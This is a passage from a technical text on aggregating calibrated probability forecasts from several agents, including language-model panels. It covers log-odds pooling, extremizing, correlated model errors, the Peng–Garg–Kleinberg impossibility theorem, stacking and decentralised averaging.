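ln(P/(1 − P)) = b + w[(ℓ₁ − b) + … + (ℓₙ − b)].

With w = 1, this is the log-odds pool derived above. With w = 1/n, it averages the agents' log-odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* recommends weights much smaller than 1 because experts' evidence usually overlaps a lot, and it cites research in which w = 2/n worked well on real forecasts. With that weight, ten agents at 0.8 count as two, which gives 0.94.

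The right weight has a simple formula in one idealised case. Assume that, within each class, the agents' log-likelihood ratios jointly follow bell curves of equal width, with a correlation of r between every pair. Then

w = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The weight w is 1 when the correlation r is zero and 1/n when the n agents are copies. In a large group, the total weight nw approaches 1/r, so a total of 2 is appropriate for a correlation of about one half. Adding more agents with the same correlation to a large group barely changes the total.

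Forecasters often do the same thing in two steps. They average the probabilities and then push the average away from one half, which they call extremizing. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) multiply the log-odds of the average by a constant, a, which is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1/a. Setting a = 2.5 turns 0.6 into 0.73 and 0.8 into 0.97.

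Their first reason for extremizing is random error. If the best available estimate is 0.9, a forecaster can err upwards by at most 0.1 but downwards by as much as 0.9, so errors tend to pull the average towards 0.5. This happens even when everyone has the same evidence. Taking the median avoids this pull, and averaging log-odds arguably does too.

The second reason, which also explains the underconfident averages in the previous section, is that each forecaster allows for evidence that others may have. It applies to the median too, but only when the forecasters have different evidence. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the average forecast of a team working closely together needs little extremizing, while forecasts from very different sources need a lot.

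Sometimes the combined forecast should be made less extreme instead. Baron and colleagues found data in which the best a was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information can have the same effect even if every forecaster is calibrated. Suppose agent B sees everything that agent A sees and more. If A reports 0.9 and B reports 0.6, the right answer is 0.6, since B has already taken A's evidence into account. The average of 0.75 is too high, and extremizing would raise it further. Lichtendahl and colleagues also measure extremeness from the base rate, for the reason given in the previous section. Where it rains on 10% of days, a forecast of 40% is more extreme than one of 30%, even though it is closer to 50%.

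Extremizing works on some real forecasts. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* compared several methods on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. A factor derived from theory beat most of the alternatives and did about as well as a constant factor optimised for the data. But Metaculus forecasters are mostly people, whose errors are usually much less correlated than those of language models, so a factor that suits them is probably too strong for a panel of language models.

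### How often separately trained models make the same errors

Kim and colleagues also examined 349 models from a HuggingFace leaderboard, on questions that mostly had ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choice among the wrong options. Every pair agreed more often than its chance level. In the 71-model comparison described earlier, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. A coordinator who counted those two models as separate sources would be counting almost all of the same evidence twice.

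For panels, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to classify pairs of sentences, for example by whether one follows from the other. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. Kohli converted the average correlation between the models' errors into an effective number of votes,

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

which is the total weight from the idealised case above, though here r measures the correlation between right-or-wrong results rather than between strengths of evidence.

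| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective votes from nine models | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence. At this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

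Some of this shared error may come from the labels. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, and a model that gave the same answer as a large minority of them counts as wrong. But sorting the MNLI items by how much the annotators disagreed explained only 7% of the shortfall from independence, or 13.5% with a finer sorting. The comparison with the best model also slightly favors that model, because Kohli identified it from the same results.

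Legal questions give a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes the vote's weakness to correlated errors, but giving weaker models an equal vote could also explain part of it.

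Correlations between pairs still don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them. One possibility is that either all three are right or exactly two are wrong, so all three never fail together. Another is that either all three are wrong or exactly one is, so all three fail together a quarter of the time.

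Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and measures how much it matters. If all the models are wrong on a share β of cases, no vote, cascade or other rule that picks one of their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Among 67 models from 21 providers, β was 5.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on 17 of 330 problems, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by all 67 models. On graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, β was 12.7%.

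Shared errors can also have high confidence scores. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and a Claude model had average confidence scores of about 0.85 and 0.78 for their shared errors on graduate-level science questions. There were only 12 such errors and the result wasn't statistically significant, so these figures are a reason for caution but not reliable estimates.

Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. At matched rates of acceptance, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text answers were false, and this check could prove that at least 11% were. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those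 answers are consistent. A low count of contradictions is therefore not evidence that the models are independent.

These results make a weight of 1 in the log-odds pool very hard to defend for a group of language models, but they don't directly give the correct weight. They measure errors in answers, while the weight depends on the correlation between the agents' evidence within each class. The very high correlations that Wang found between classifiers' outputs don't measure this either, since accurate classifiers agree whenever they are right.

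### Fifteen cases where calibration isn't enough

So far, not knowing the overlap has mainly made the combined probability too high or too low. It can also make the combined decision less accurate than either agent's own. The table shows two sets of fifteen cases. Two agents each report either 0.9 or 0.4, and each pair of scores occurs as often in one set as in the other.

| Scores of agents 1 and 2 | Cases | Positive in set 1 | Positive in set 2 |
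|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Both agents are calibrated in both sets. In set 1, for example, agent 1 reports 0.9 ten times, and nine of those cases are positive. It reports 0.4 five times, and two of those are positive. If it answers "positive" at 0.9 and "negative" at 0.4, it gets nine right in the first group and three in the second, or 12 out of 15. Agent 2 does equally well.

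In set 1, averaging does worse than either agent alone. In the two cases where the agents disagree, the average is 0.65, so the coordinator answers "positive" and is wrong both times. It gets 9 + 0 + 2 = 11 cases right. Following the more confident agent gives the same answers, since 0.9 is further from 0.5 than 0.4 is. The log-odds pool, with the base rate of 11/15, gives 0.69 for the two disagreements, so it also gets both wrong.

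A coordinator who knew the joint pattern would answer "negative" whenever the agents disagreed and get 13 right. But the same rule gets only 11 right in set 2, where the cases they disagree on are positive, while averaging gets 13.

| Cases right out of 15 | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Either agent alone | 12 | 12 |
| Average, or follow the more confident | 11 | 13 |
| "Positive" only if both agents say so | 13 | 11 |

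The coordinator can't use the scores alone to tell the two sets apart, however many cases it sees. Both sets have the same base rate, the same accuracy for each agent, and the same frequency of every pair of scores. They differ only in how often cases with a given pair of scores are positive.

### The theorem of Peng, Garg and Kleinberg

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that every fixed rule for combining calibrated probabilities has this weakness, unless the rule amounts to always trusting the same agent.

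Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions. A setting consists of a population of cases with true answers, plus n agents that are calibrated on that population. Left alone, an agent says yes when its probability is above 0.5, so a report of p is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. A collaboration strategy is a fixed function that takes the agents' probabilities and returns yes or no:

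C(p₁, …, pₙ) = 0 or 1.

Averaging, majority voting and following the most confident agent are all strategies of this kind. Peng and colleagues call a strategy reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent. They call it non-collaborative if it adopts the same agent's answer whenever no agent reports exactly 0 or 1. (If that agent reports exactly 0.5, the strategy must always break the tie in the same way.) They prove that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative.

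A reliable strategy only has to perform at least as well as the worst agent, but no strategy that sometimes overrules each of its agents can guarantee even that.

The proof constructs a setting in which the strategy fails. For averaging with two agents, it starts with a pair of reports where the average overrules agent 2, such as 0.9 and 0.4. Their average is 0.65, which means yes, so the proof sets the true answer to no in those cases. It then adds other cases to keep the agents calibrated.

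| Group | Cases | True answer | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | 3 | no | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Confuses agent 1 | 27 | yes | 0.9 | 1 |
| Confuses agent 2 | 2 | yes | 1 | 0.4 |

Agent 1 can't distinguish the trap from the second group, so it reports 0.9 for all 30 of those cases, of which 27 are yes. Agent 2 can't distinguish the trap from the third group, so it reports 0.4 for those five cases, of which two are yes. Each agent recognises the remaining group with certainty. Averaging their scores gets only the three trap cases wrong, for 29 out of 32. Agent 1 alone also gets 29. Agent 2 alone says no to both the trap and the third group, so it gets only the two yes cases in the third group wrong, for 30 out of 32.

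In this setting, averaging is less accurate than agent 2 and as accurate as agent 1. Swapping the agents' roles gives a second setting, where averaging is less accurate than agent 1 and as accurate as agent 2. When we combine the two settings, both agents are still calibrated, and each gets 59 of the 64 cases right, while averaging gets 58.

The same construction works for any strategy and any number of agents. If the strategy doesn't simply follow agent k, then some set of reports makes it overrule agent k. The trap is a group of cases with those reports on which the strategy is wrong. Each agent also has a group of cases that it can't tell apart from the trap, sized so that its report is calibrated. An agent that agrees with the strategy on the trap is wrong there but right everywhere else, so the strategy can't beat it. An agent that disagrees is right on the trap and wrong only on its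 own group, which is smaller than the trap. Agent k disagrees, so it beats the strategy. Combining one such setting for each agent gives a setting in which the strategy does worse than every agent.

The failure doesn't depend on the perhaps artificial certainty that the agents in this construction have about many cases. It also occurs in the fifteen-case example, where the agents report only 0.9 and 0.4.

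### The exception for certainty

The theorem lets a strategy depart from its chosen agent when another agent reports exactly 0 or 1. A calibrated agent is right every time it reports 1, whatever the other agents know. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one agent make the decisions and the other overrule it only to correct obvious mistakes.

A report of 0.95 doesn't qualify, because its 95% accuracy is an average over all the cases that receive it. The coordinator would use it only where the other agent disagrees, and its accuracy may be very different in those cases. In set 1, each agent's reports of 0.9 are right 90% of the time overall, but never when the other agent reports 0.4.

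In practice, the exception is hard to use. An agent with a true error rate of 3% on its "certain" cases would still get all 100 of them right in calibration about one time in twenty. Some models also report complete certainty when it isn't justified, like the small language model in *The Illusion of Certainty*. An override is safer when it rests on something other than a score, such as a computer-checked proof.

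### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem is about the worst case over all possible settings, so it doesn't imply that bad settings are common or that averaging usually fails. Averaging clearly improved accuracy in the earlier examples of handwriting recognition and image classification. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which teams of people and AI systems did worse on average than the better of the two alone. That fits the theorem but doesn't confirm it, because people also misjudge when to trust a machine, and because the better member is harder to beat than the worse one.

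The result also depends on measuring success by the share of right answers. It is consistent with the earlier finding that the Brier score of averaged probabilities is never worse than the agents' mean Brier score. In set 1, averaging improves the probabilities, lowering the Brier score from 0.14 for each agent to 0.132, but makes the yes-or-no decisions less accurate. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two answers.

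It also covers only deterministic rules. If a coordinator picks an agent at random for each case, its expected accuracy is the average of the agents' accuracies, which can't be below that of the worst agent. But this guarantee is of little use, because the expected accuracy of random picking can never exceed that of the best agent.

Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which combining agents has useful guarantees. One is that the agents' evidence is independent given the true answer. The log-odds pool then gives the correct probability, and no other rule based on the same scores can be more accurate. Independence also explains why the majority vote of a large jury can be more accurate than any single juror.

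Independence between the reports themselves is not enough, as an example adapted from Satopää and colleagues shows. Two calibrated agents each report 0.6 half the time and 0.4 the other half, and neither report helps to predict the other. When both report 0.6, the true probability can still be anything from 0.4 to 1. For instance, it is 0.4 if 80% of cases are positive when the agents disagree and none are positive when both report 0.4. Checking for the right kind of independence requires cases with known answers, and the measurements above suggest that language models would usually fail the check.

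The other condition is knowledge of how the agents' reports and the true answers occur together. Partial knowledge can be enough. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who forecasts a quantity and can also consult an AI system. The person can compare the two sets of forecasts cheaply but doesn't know how accurate the system is. In their main model, where all errors follow bell curves, some fixed use of the system's forecasts is guaranteed to reduce the person's squared error if

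γ < δ × (variance of the person's forecast given the truth) / (total variance of the person's forecast).

Here γ is the highest plausible covariance between the two agents' errors, and δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the system's forecast and the truth. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive δ is enough. If they are positively correlated, the system has to be more informative or the person less accurate. For example, if error accounts for half the variance in the person's forecasts, γ must be less than half of δ.

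Byun and Wilder found positive correlations between the errors of people and language models on real forecasting and social science questions. Telling a model to focus on factors that others might have missed lowered the correlations but didn't reliably remove them. A guarantee is still possible in that range, but only for someone who can quantify γ and δ, which both depend on the true answers. In the fifteen-case example, the coordinator needs even less information, because the true answers to a few cases on which the agents disagreed would show whether it was facing set 1 or set 2.

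## Learning the combination from jointly labelled data

A coordinator with jointly labelled data can learn a combination rule, rather than assume one, by fitting it to how the agents' scores overlap. The usual method is stacking, in which a second, much simpler model takes the agents' scores as inputs.

### Stacking step by step

For yes-or-no questions, the second model is often a logistic regression on log-odds:

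logit p = b + w₁ logit p₁ + … + wₙ logit pₙ,

where logit p is the log-odds of p. The agents themselves don't change. The coordinator

1. collects labelled cases that no agent trained on and runs every agent on each of them;
2. converts the scores to log-odds, after replacing any 0 or 1 with a slightly less extreme value;
3. finds the offset b and the weights that give the lowest log loss on these cases;
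4. freezes them and applies the formula to new cases.

This formula reduces to Platt scaling on log-odds when there is only one agent, and to the log-odds pool when every weight is 1 and the offset removes the repeated base rates. Stacking fits the weights and offset to the joint data. In the example with agents A, B and C, stacking with enough joint data would give A a weight of about 0.14 and the other two a weight of 1, even if nobody had calibrated A first.

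### What the weights correct

A single weight can correct for miscalibration and for shared information at the same time. Suppose two calibrated agents judge cases with a base rate of one half. The stronger is right 84% of the time and the weaker 69%. Within each class their log-odds jointly follow bell curves, with standard deviations s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1 and a correlation of r. The best weights are then

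w₁ = (1 − r s₂/s₁)/(1 − r²) and w₂ = (1 − r s₁/s₂)/(1 − r²).

| Correlation within each class | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the stronger agent | 1 | 0.94 | 1 | 1.27 |
| Weight of the weaker agent | 1 | 0.63 | 0 | −0.78 |
| Accuracy with these weights | 86.8% | 85.2% | 84.1% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy with both weights at 1 | 86.8% | 85.0% | 82.8% | 81.5% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the weaker agent's score adds no information to the stronger agent's, so its weight is zero. At 0.7, its weight is negative because its score is mainly useful as a measure of the error the two agents share, which the coordinator can subtract. Adding the log-odds at this correlation does worse than using the stronger agent's score alone.

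If the stronger agent becomes overconfident and doubles all its log-odds, its best weight halves and the combined probabilities don't change. A weight therefore doesn't measure how far an agent can be trusted. An agent can have a weight of 0.5 because it is overconfident or because it duplicates information from other agents, and one with a weight of zero may still be useful if a better agent becomes unavailable.

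Some versions of stacking require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. This prevents large negative weights that fit noise, but without an offset the result is a weighted average of log-odds, which stays underconfident when the agents' evidence is independent.

### Why the cases must be new to every agent

Suppose agent A has memorised its training cases. It always reports 0.99, and it is right on 99% of the cases it trained on but only 70% of new ones. Agent B always reports 0.8 and is right on 80% of both. If the coordinator fits the weights to A's training cases and the agents' errors are independent, both agents get a weight of 1. A's log-odds of 4.6 then outweigh B's 1.4, so the combination always follows A and is right on only 70% of new cases. If the coordinator fits the weights to new cases instead, A's weight is 0.18, the combination follows B whenever the two disagree,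 and accuracy is 80%.

A team that trains all the agents can avoid setting data aside permanently. It splits the labelled cases into, say, five parts, trains each agent on four of them, records the agent's scores on the fifth, and repeats this until every case has scores from agents that weren't trained on it. A coordinator that works with other people's agents can't retrain them, so it needs cases that none of them were trained on. That is hard to guarantee when the agents are language models trained on much of the public web.

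### How much joint data stacking needs

With two classes and n agents, the coordinator fits n + 1 numbers. With k classes, it could fit one weight per agent and one offset per class, which makes n + k numbers. It could instead let every probability from every agent affect every class, which takes k(nk + 1) numbers.

| | One weight per agent, one offset per class | Every output affects every class |
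|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 10 classes | 15 | 510 |
| 10 agents, 10 classes | 20 | 1,010 |
| 10 agents, 1,000 classes | 1,010 | 10,001,000 |

The weights are harder to estimate when the agents are similar, because many ways of dividing the weight between them fit the data almost equally well. For two agents, the number of cases needed to estimate each weight to a given precision grows roughly as 1/(1 − r²), where r is now the correlation between their log-odds over all cases. At 0.98, about the level that Wang measured between classifiers' outputs on network attacks, this requires 25 times as many cases as for uncorrelated agents. The total of the two weights is much easier to estimate, so a penalty that pulls the weights towards a common value removes much of the noise and does little harm. Noisy weights may also partly explain why simple averages so often beat elaborate schemes in forecasting.

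Learned combiners also have practical drawbacks. Minary, Pichon and colleagues point out in *Evidential joint calibration of binary SVM classifiers* that they need one training set common to all the classifiers, and need refitting whenever a classifier is added. They also need refitting when an owner replaces a model with a new version.

### What a linear combiner cannot capture

Joint data don't help if the combiner is too simple to use them. At the best fit, logistic regression satisfies

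Σ(y − p) = 0 and Σ(y − p) logit pᵢ = 0 for every agent i,

where the sums run over the labelled cases. The true answers therefore affect the fit only through the number of positive cases and the total of each agent's log-odds over those cases.

In the fifteen-case example, these totals are the same in both sets, so stacking produces the same formula for each. This formula gives a probability of 0.92 when both agents report 0.9, 0.70 when they disagree and 0.32 when both report 0.4. The coordinator therefore answers "positive" on the disagreements and gets 11 cases right in set 1, fewer than either agent alone, even though it fitted the formula to that same set.

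This holds beyond the example. If an agent is calibrated, the share of positives at each score is known in advance over many cases, and so is the agent's total. So the fitted weights depend only on how often the agents' scores occur together. A coordinator with calibrated agents could in principle fit this formula without joint labels, using only a large set of unlabelled cases that all the agents have scored. A linear combiner can't use the extra information in joint labels about which pairs of scores go with which answers.

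Adding a term for the product of two agents' log-odds fixes the fifteen-case example, because the formula can then treat disagreements separately. The fit needs a penalty, because each kind of disagreement occurs only once in the example and an unpenalized fit would set that kind's probability to exactly 0 or 1. The number of product terms grows quickly with the number of agents, reaching 45 for ten.

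A linear combiner also keeps each agent's weight fixed across cases. If a network reads adults' X-rays well and children's badly, its single weight will be too low for adults and too high for children. The coordinator can add the patient's age as an input or fit separate weights for children, but either option requires more labelled cases.

### Calibrating before combining, after combining, or both

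Calibrating the agents before combining them changes how much each one contributes, which can change which answer wins and how the combined scores rank cases. An increasing calibration map fitted after pooling changes neither the winning answer nor the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same. It only brings the final probabilities closer to observed frequencies.

| Calibration | Labelled data | Can change the pool's ranking | Final probabilities |
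|---|---|---|---|
| Before pooling | each agent's own | yes | generally miscalibrated |
| After pooling | joint | not with an increasing map | calibrated |
| Both | both kinds | yes | calibrated |

The calibration in the last column is only approximate, because any map comes from a finite sample.

When stacking on log-odds, fitting a temperature or a Platt map to each agent first is redundant. If an agent's log-odds are divided by T, the stacking fit multiplies that agent's weight by T to compensate. Calibrating first still helps when an agent's miscalibration isn't linear in log-odds, or when a penalty pulls the weights toward each other, since equal weights make sense only for scores on a common scale.

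Bella Sanjuán, Ferri Ramírez and colleagues (2012), in *On the effect of calibration in classifier combination*, made an early systematic study of calibration before and after combination. They judged the results by squared error and AUROC, and recommended several arrangements of the two steps rather than one. They also found that a calibration method that can reverse the order of an agent's scores gave better combinations than methods that preserve it. This makes sense if some agents' accuracy falls as their scores rise, which order-preserving methods can't represent.

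Some newer evidence supports calibrating before combining. In *Test-Time Collaborative Classification over Multi-Agent Networks*, Hu, Kayaalp and Sayed (2026) separately trained twelve small networks to recognise furniture, each from a different angle, and combined them by taking a weighted average of their log-odds. Giving each network its own temperature beforehand separated the two classes more clearly and slightly lowered the error for most sizes of training set. In a similar test with pieces of photographs, the gain was most visible when training data were scarce. A single temperature applied after averaging could not have lowered the error, because it never changes the chosen class.

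### Separate and joint calibration of support vector machines

Minary and colleagues compare two ways of combining support vector machines. The separate method calibrates each machine's score and then merges the results with a fixed rule. The joint method fits one function that maps all the scores together to a result. One version is stacking with logistic regression. Another divides the space of scores into cells and counts the positive cases in each. Cells can represent any pattern, including both fifteen-case sets, but five agents with ten bins each give 100,000 cells.

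Many cells will then hold only a few cases. Minary and colleagues handle this with evidence theory, which replaces a single probability with a range. The lower end, called belief, counts only the evidence that supports an answer, and the upper end, called plausibility, counts everything that doesn't contradict it. If all n cases in a cell are positive, the range runs from n/(n + 1) to 1, which is 0.67 to 1 for two cases and 0.99 to 1 for a hundred. A coordinator that requires a belief of 0.8 would decline to answer in the first cell and answer in the second.

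The separate method uses a fixed rule, Dempster's rule, which assumes independent evidence, much as the log-odds pool does. If two machines each give a range from 0.67 to 1, the rule raises the lower end to 0.89. That is too high if both ranges come from the same two cases. The joint method puts those cases in one cell and keeps the lower end at 0.67. Minary and colleagues report that their joint method did as well as or better than existing methods on generated and real data.

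### Combining a classifier with a person

A person often gives an answer without a score. The method that Nalisnick and colleagues analysed supplies the missing score from the person's record of answers for each true class, known as a confusion matrix. If the classifier gives class c a calibrated probability m(c) and the person answers h, the combined probability of c is proportional to

m(c) × P(h | c).

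Suppose a classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and a person labels it "dog". In past cases, this person said "dog" for 10% of cats, 70% of dogs and 40% of foxes. Multiplying each probability by the matching rate gives 0.05, 0.28 and 0.04, which rescale to 0.14 for cat, 0.76 for dog and 0.11 for fox.

Combining a person's answers with a classifier's can raise accuracy even when the person is more accurate overall. Say there are two equally common classes, and the person is right 80% of the time on each. The classifier is calibrated and reports 0.9 for its answer in 40% of cases and 0.55 in the rest, so it is right 69% of the time. The formula follows the classifier when it reports 0.9 and the person otherwise. If the two are independent given the true class, the combination is right in 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 84% of cases. The gain comes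 entirely from the variation in the classifier's confidence, since the formula would follow the person in every case if the classifier always reported 0.69.

The method needs no jointly labelled data, because the person's table comes from the person's own record and the classifier's calibration map comes from the classifier's. With k classes, the table contains k(k − 1) independent frequencies, or 90 for ten classes, so estimating how often rare mistakes occur takes either many cases or a few imaginary cases added to each cell.

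The formula assumes independence, which joint data make simple to check. Among photographs of dogs, the classifier's average probability for "dog" should be the same whether the person was right or wrong. If it is higher when the person was right, the same photographs are hard for both the classifier and the person, and the formula will be overconfident when the two agree. The coordinator can then fit a stacking formula instead, with the person's answer as an input.

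### Averaging with neighbours

Sometimes there is no coordinator. Sensors or vehicles may be able to reach only a few others, and companies may not want to hand their outputs to a central party. In the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974 to describe how people reach a consensus, each agent repeatedly replaces its score with a weighted average of its own score and those of its neighbours:

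new score of i = Σⱼ τᵢⱼ × (current score of j),

where τᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

Suppose three agents are arranged in a row, so that only agent 2 can reach both others. Each gives equal weight to itself and to each agent it can reach.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.450 |
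| 2 | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.558 | 0.538 |
| Limit | 0.557 | 0.557 | 0.557 |

The limit is a linear pool of the original scores with weights of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Agent 2 gets the largest weight because of its position, whether or not it is more accurate. Further rounds mix the scores but add no evidence, so a consensus of calibrated probabilities is underconfident, like any other linear pool.

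### Trust from local validation

Mendler-Dünner, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Test-time collective prediction*, base the weights on accuracy. Their agents predict a number, such as a house price, and each holds its own labelled data. For a new case, agent i finds the most similar cases in its own data, runs every agent's model on them and computes each model's mean squared error. Its trust in agent j is

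τᵢⱼ = (1/errorᵢⱼ) / Σₖ (1/errorᵢₖ).

Errors of 1, 2 and 4 thus give trust of 57%, 29% and 14%. The agents then average repeatedly until they agree. Because each agent recomputes its trust for every case, the group can favour different models in different regions, unlike a single set of stacking weights.

As the agents' data grow, the final weights approach the inverse of each model's squared error near the new case. These weights give the best linear combination if the models' errors average zero and are uncorrelated. Because the method assesses each model separately, it doesn't detect overlap between models. A copy of a model gets as much weight as the original, whereas stacking would divide one weight between them.

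Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated five agents, each of which fitted a straight-line model to 200 cases from its own part of a curve. Their method's mean squared error was 0.00046, less than a fiftieth of the error from equal averaging. The best single model had an error of 0.05. On five real datasets with three types of model each, equal averaging had a higher error than their method in all fifteen comparisons, by 0.1% to 96%. They also compared their method with a central scheme that set its weights locally from additional validation data. The central scheme's error was higher in twelve comparisons and lower in three, and the difference was never more than 6%.

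The algorithm takes the similar cases from the agent's own training data, which is a weakness because an agent whose model has memorised them will rate that model as almost perfect. In the DeGroot model, agents that place more trust in themselves have more influence on the result. If one of two agents gives itself 99% of its trust and the other divides its trust equally, the first ends up with 98% of the total weight. Using held-out local cases would avoid this problem. The agents must also be able to query one another's models, which not every owner will allow.

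The same procedure could in principle use Brier scores to weight agents that give probabilities, though the result would need recalibrating like any other linear pool.

### Centring scores before exchange

Hu and colleagues apply the DeGroot model to classification. Each agent sees its own view of the same case, such as one camera angle, and computes the log-odds for one of two classes. Before sending this score, it subtracts its average score on its training cases. The agents then repeatedly average their scores with their neighbours' scores, and each chooses a class by the sign of its result.

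In terms of the stacking formula, centring estimates the offset b without joint data, while the network sets the weights. Centring corrects an agent that leans towards one class in every case, but not one whose log-odds are always too large, so adding a temperature can still help.

Centring relies on the classes being equally common. Suppose an agent's scores average +2 for positive cases and −2 for negative ones, which is ideal for a threshold of zero. If 90% of its training cases are negative, its overall average is −1.6. Subtracting that moves the two class averages to 3.6 and −0.4, and many negative cases will end up on the wrong side of the threshold. Hu and colleagues assume balanced classes and show that centring improves the expected margin only if the training average is closer to the midpoint between the two class averages than zero is. In their photograph test, centred and uncentred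 scores did about equally well.

Their error bound depends on this margin. Let δ be a distance such that the network's combined score averages above δ for positive cases and below −δ for negative ones. If the raw scores lie between −β and β, and the agents average until they agree, the chance of a wrong answer is at most

exp(−δ² / (2τβ² Σπᵢ²)).

Here πᵢ is agent i's share of the influence, and τ is 1 if the views are independent given the class and larger if they are not. The bound improves rapidly as the margin grows, and it weakens when a few agents dominate or the views are strongly dependent. With a margin of half of β, it guarantees an error rate below 88% for one agent and below 22% for twelve equally influential agents with independent views. If τ is 12, the guarantee for those twelve agents is no better than for one. The bound is loose even with independent views, so it is better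 for comparing networks than for predicting error rates.

Stopping early reduces the guaranteed margin, but the reduction shrinks geometrically with each round completed. Sending rounded scores adds a penalty that falls by a factor of about four for every extra bit, but rounding errors accumulate, so the guarantee can get worse with more rounds.

All this applies only if training produced the margin, and the bound on the chance that it didn't is weaker when agents train independently. Suppose a fixed number of labelled cases, all of the same kind, could either train one central model or be split equally among K agents. Splitting them divides the exponent of the bound by K. With twelve agents, a bound of 2e⁻²⁴ for the central model, which is practically zero, becomes 2e⁻², or 27%, for the network. Smaller training sets also make overfitting more likely, which weakens the bound further. These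 figures are upper bounds, not measured error rates, and the comparison doesn't cover agents with different kinds of data, for which a single central model might not be possible.

The experiments used two tasks, with 200 repetitions.

| | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3D objects (ModelNet40) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | cat or dog | dresser or nightstand |
| Agents | 9 | 12 |
| View of each agent | one square of a 3 × 3 grid | one camera angle |
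| Most labelled cases per agent | 10,000 | 400 |

On the photographs, cooperation consistently beat working alone and was competitive with combination rules that a central party had fitted to joint data. Most of the gain came in the first few rounds. Training the nine networks jointly again gave a lower error than training them independently, but joint training needs the same labelled images at every agent and constant communication. With 8,000 training and 2,000 validation images, it takes 162,000 transmissions for each pass through the data, while independent training takes none.

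On the 3D objects, cooperation helped less when training sets were small, and some agents did better alone. Hu and colleagues also added noise to the scores and varied how much of it the agents shared. As the shared part grew, each agent's own error rate barely changed, but the benefit of cooperating steadily shrank. Agents that sent exaggerated scores with the sign reversed did more damage than agents whose scores were noisy or stuck at zero, as one would expect from an average of unbounded log-odds.

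### Agents that know only some classes

Averaging also works poorly when an agent has never learned some of the classes, because its probabilities for the classes it knows add up to 1 even when none of them is right. In *Classification with a Network of Partially Informative Agents*, Yao and Sundaram (2024) have each agent give every class it doesn't know the same belief as its most likely known class, and then rescale. The agents combine their beliefs by taking the minimum for each class instead of the average, so a class keeps a high belief only if no agent has evidence against it.

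Suppose the animal is a dog. One agent covers only cats and dogs and gives them 0.2 and 0.8, so fox also gets 0.8. After rescaling, its scores for cat, dog and fox are 0.11, 0.44 and 0.44. A second agent covers only dogs and foxes and gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Its rescaled scores, in the same order, are 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18. A third covers only cats and foxes and scores them equally, so each of the three classes gets a third. The minimums across the agents are 0.11, 0.33 and 0.18, which rescale to 0.18, 0.54 and 0.28. Dog therefore has the highest combined score.

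A single observation may not be enough to identify an object's class, but Yao and Sundaram assume a stream of observations of the same object. They prove that, under certain conditions, every agent's belief in the true class then approaches 1. One condition is that for every pair of classes, at least one agent can tell them apart. In their simulations, taking the minimum worked better than taking the average or the maximum. But like the product rule in Kittler and colleagues' experiment, the minimum lets a single overconfident agent eliminate the right answer.

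## Correcting confidence as outcomes arrive

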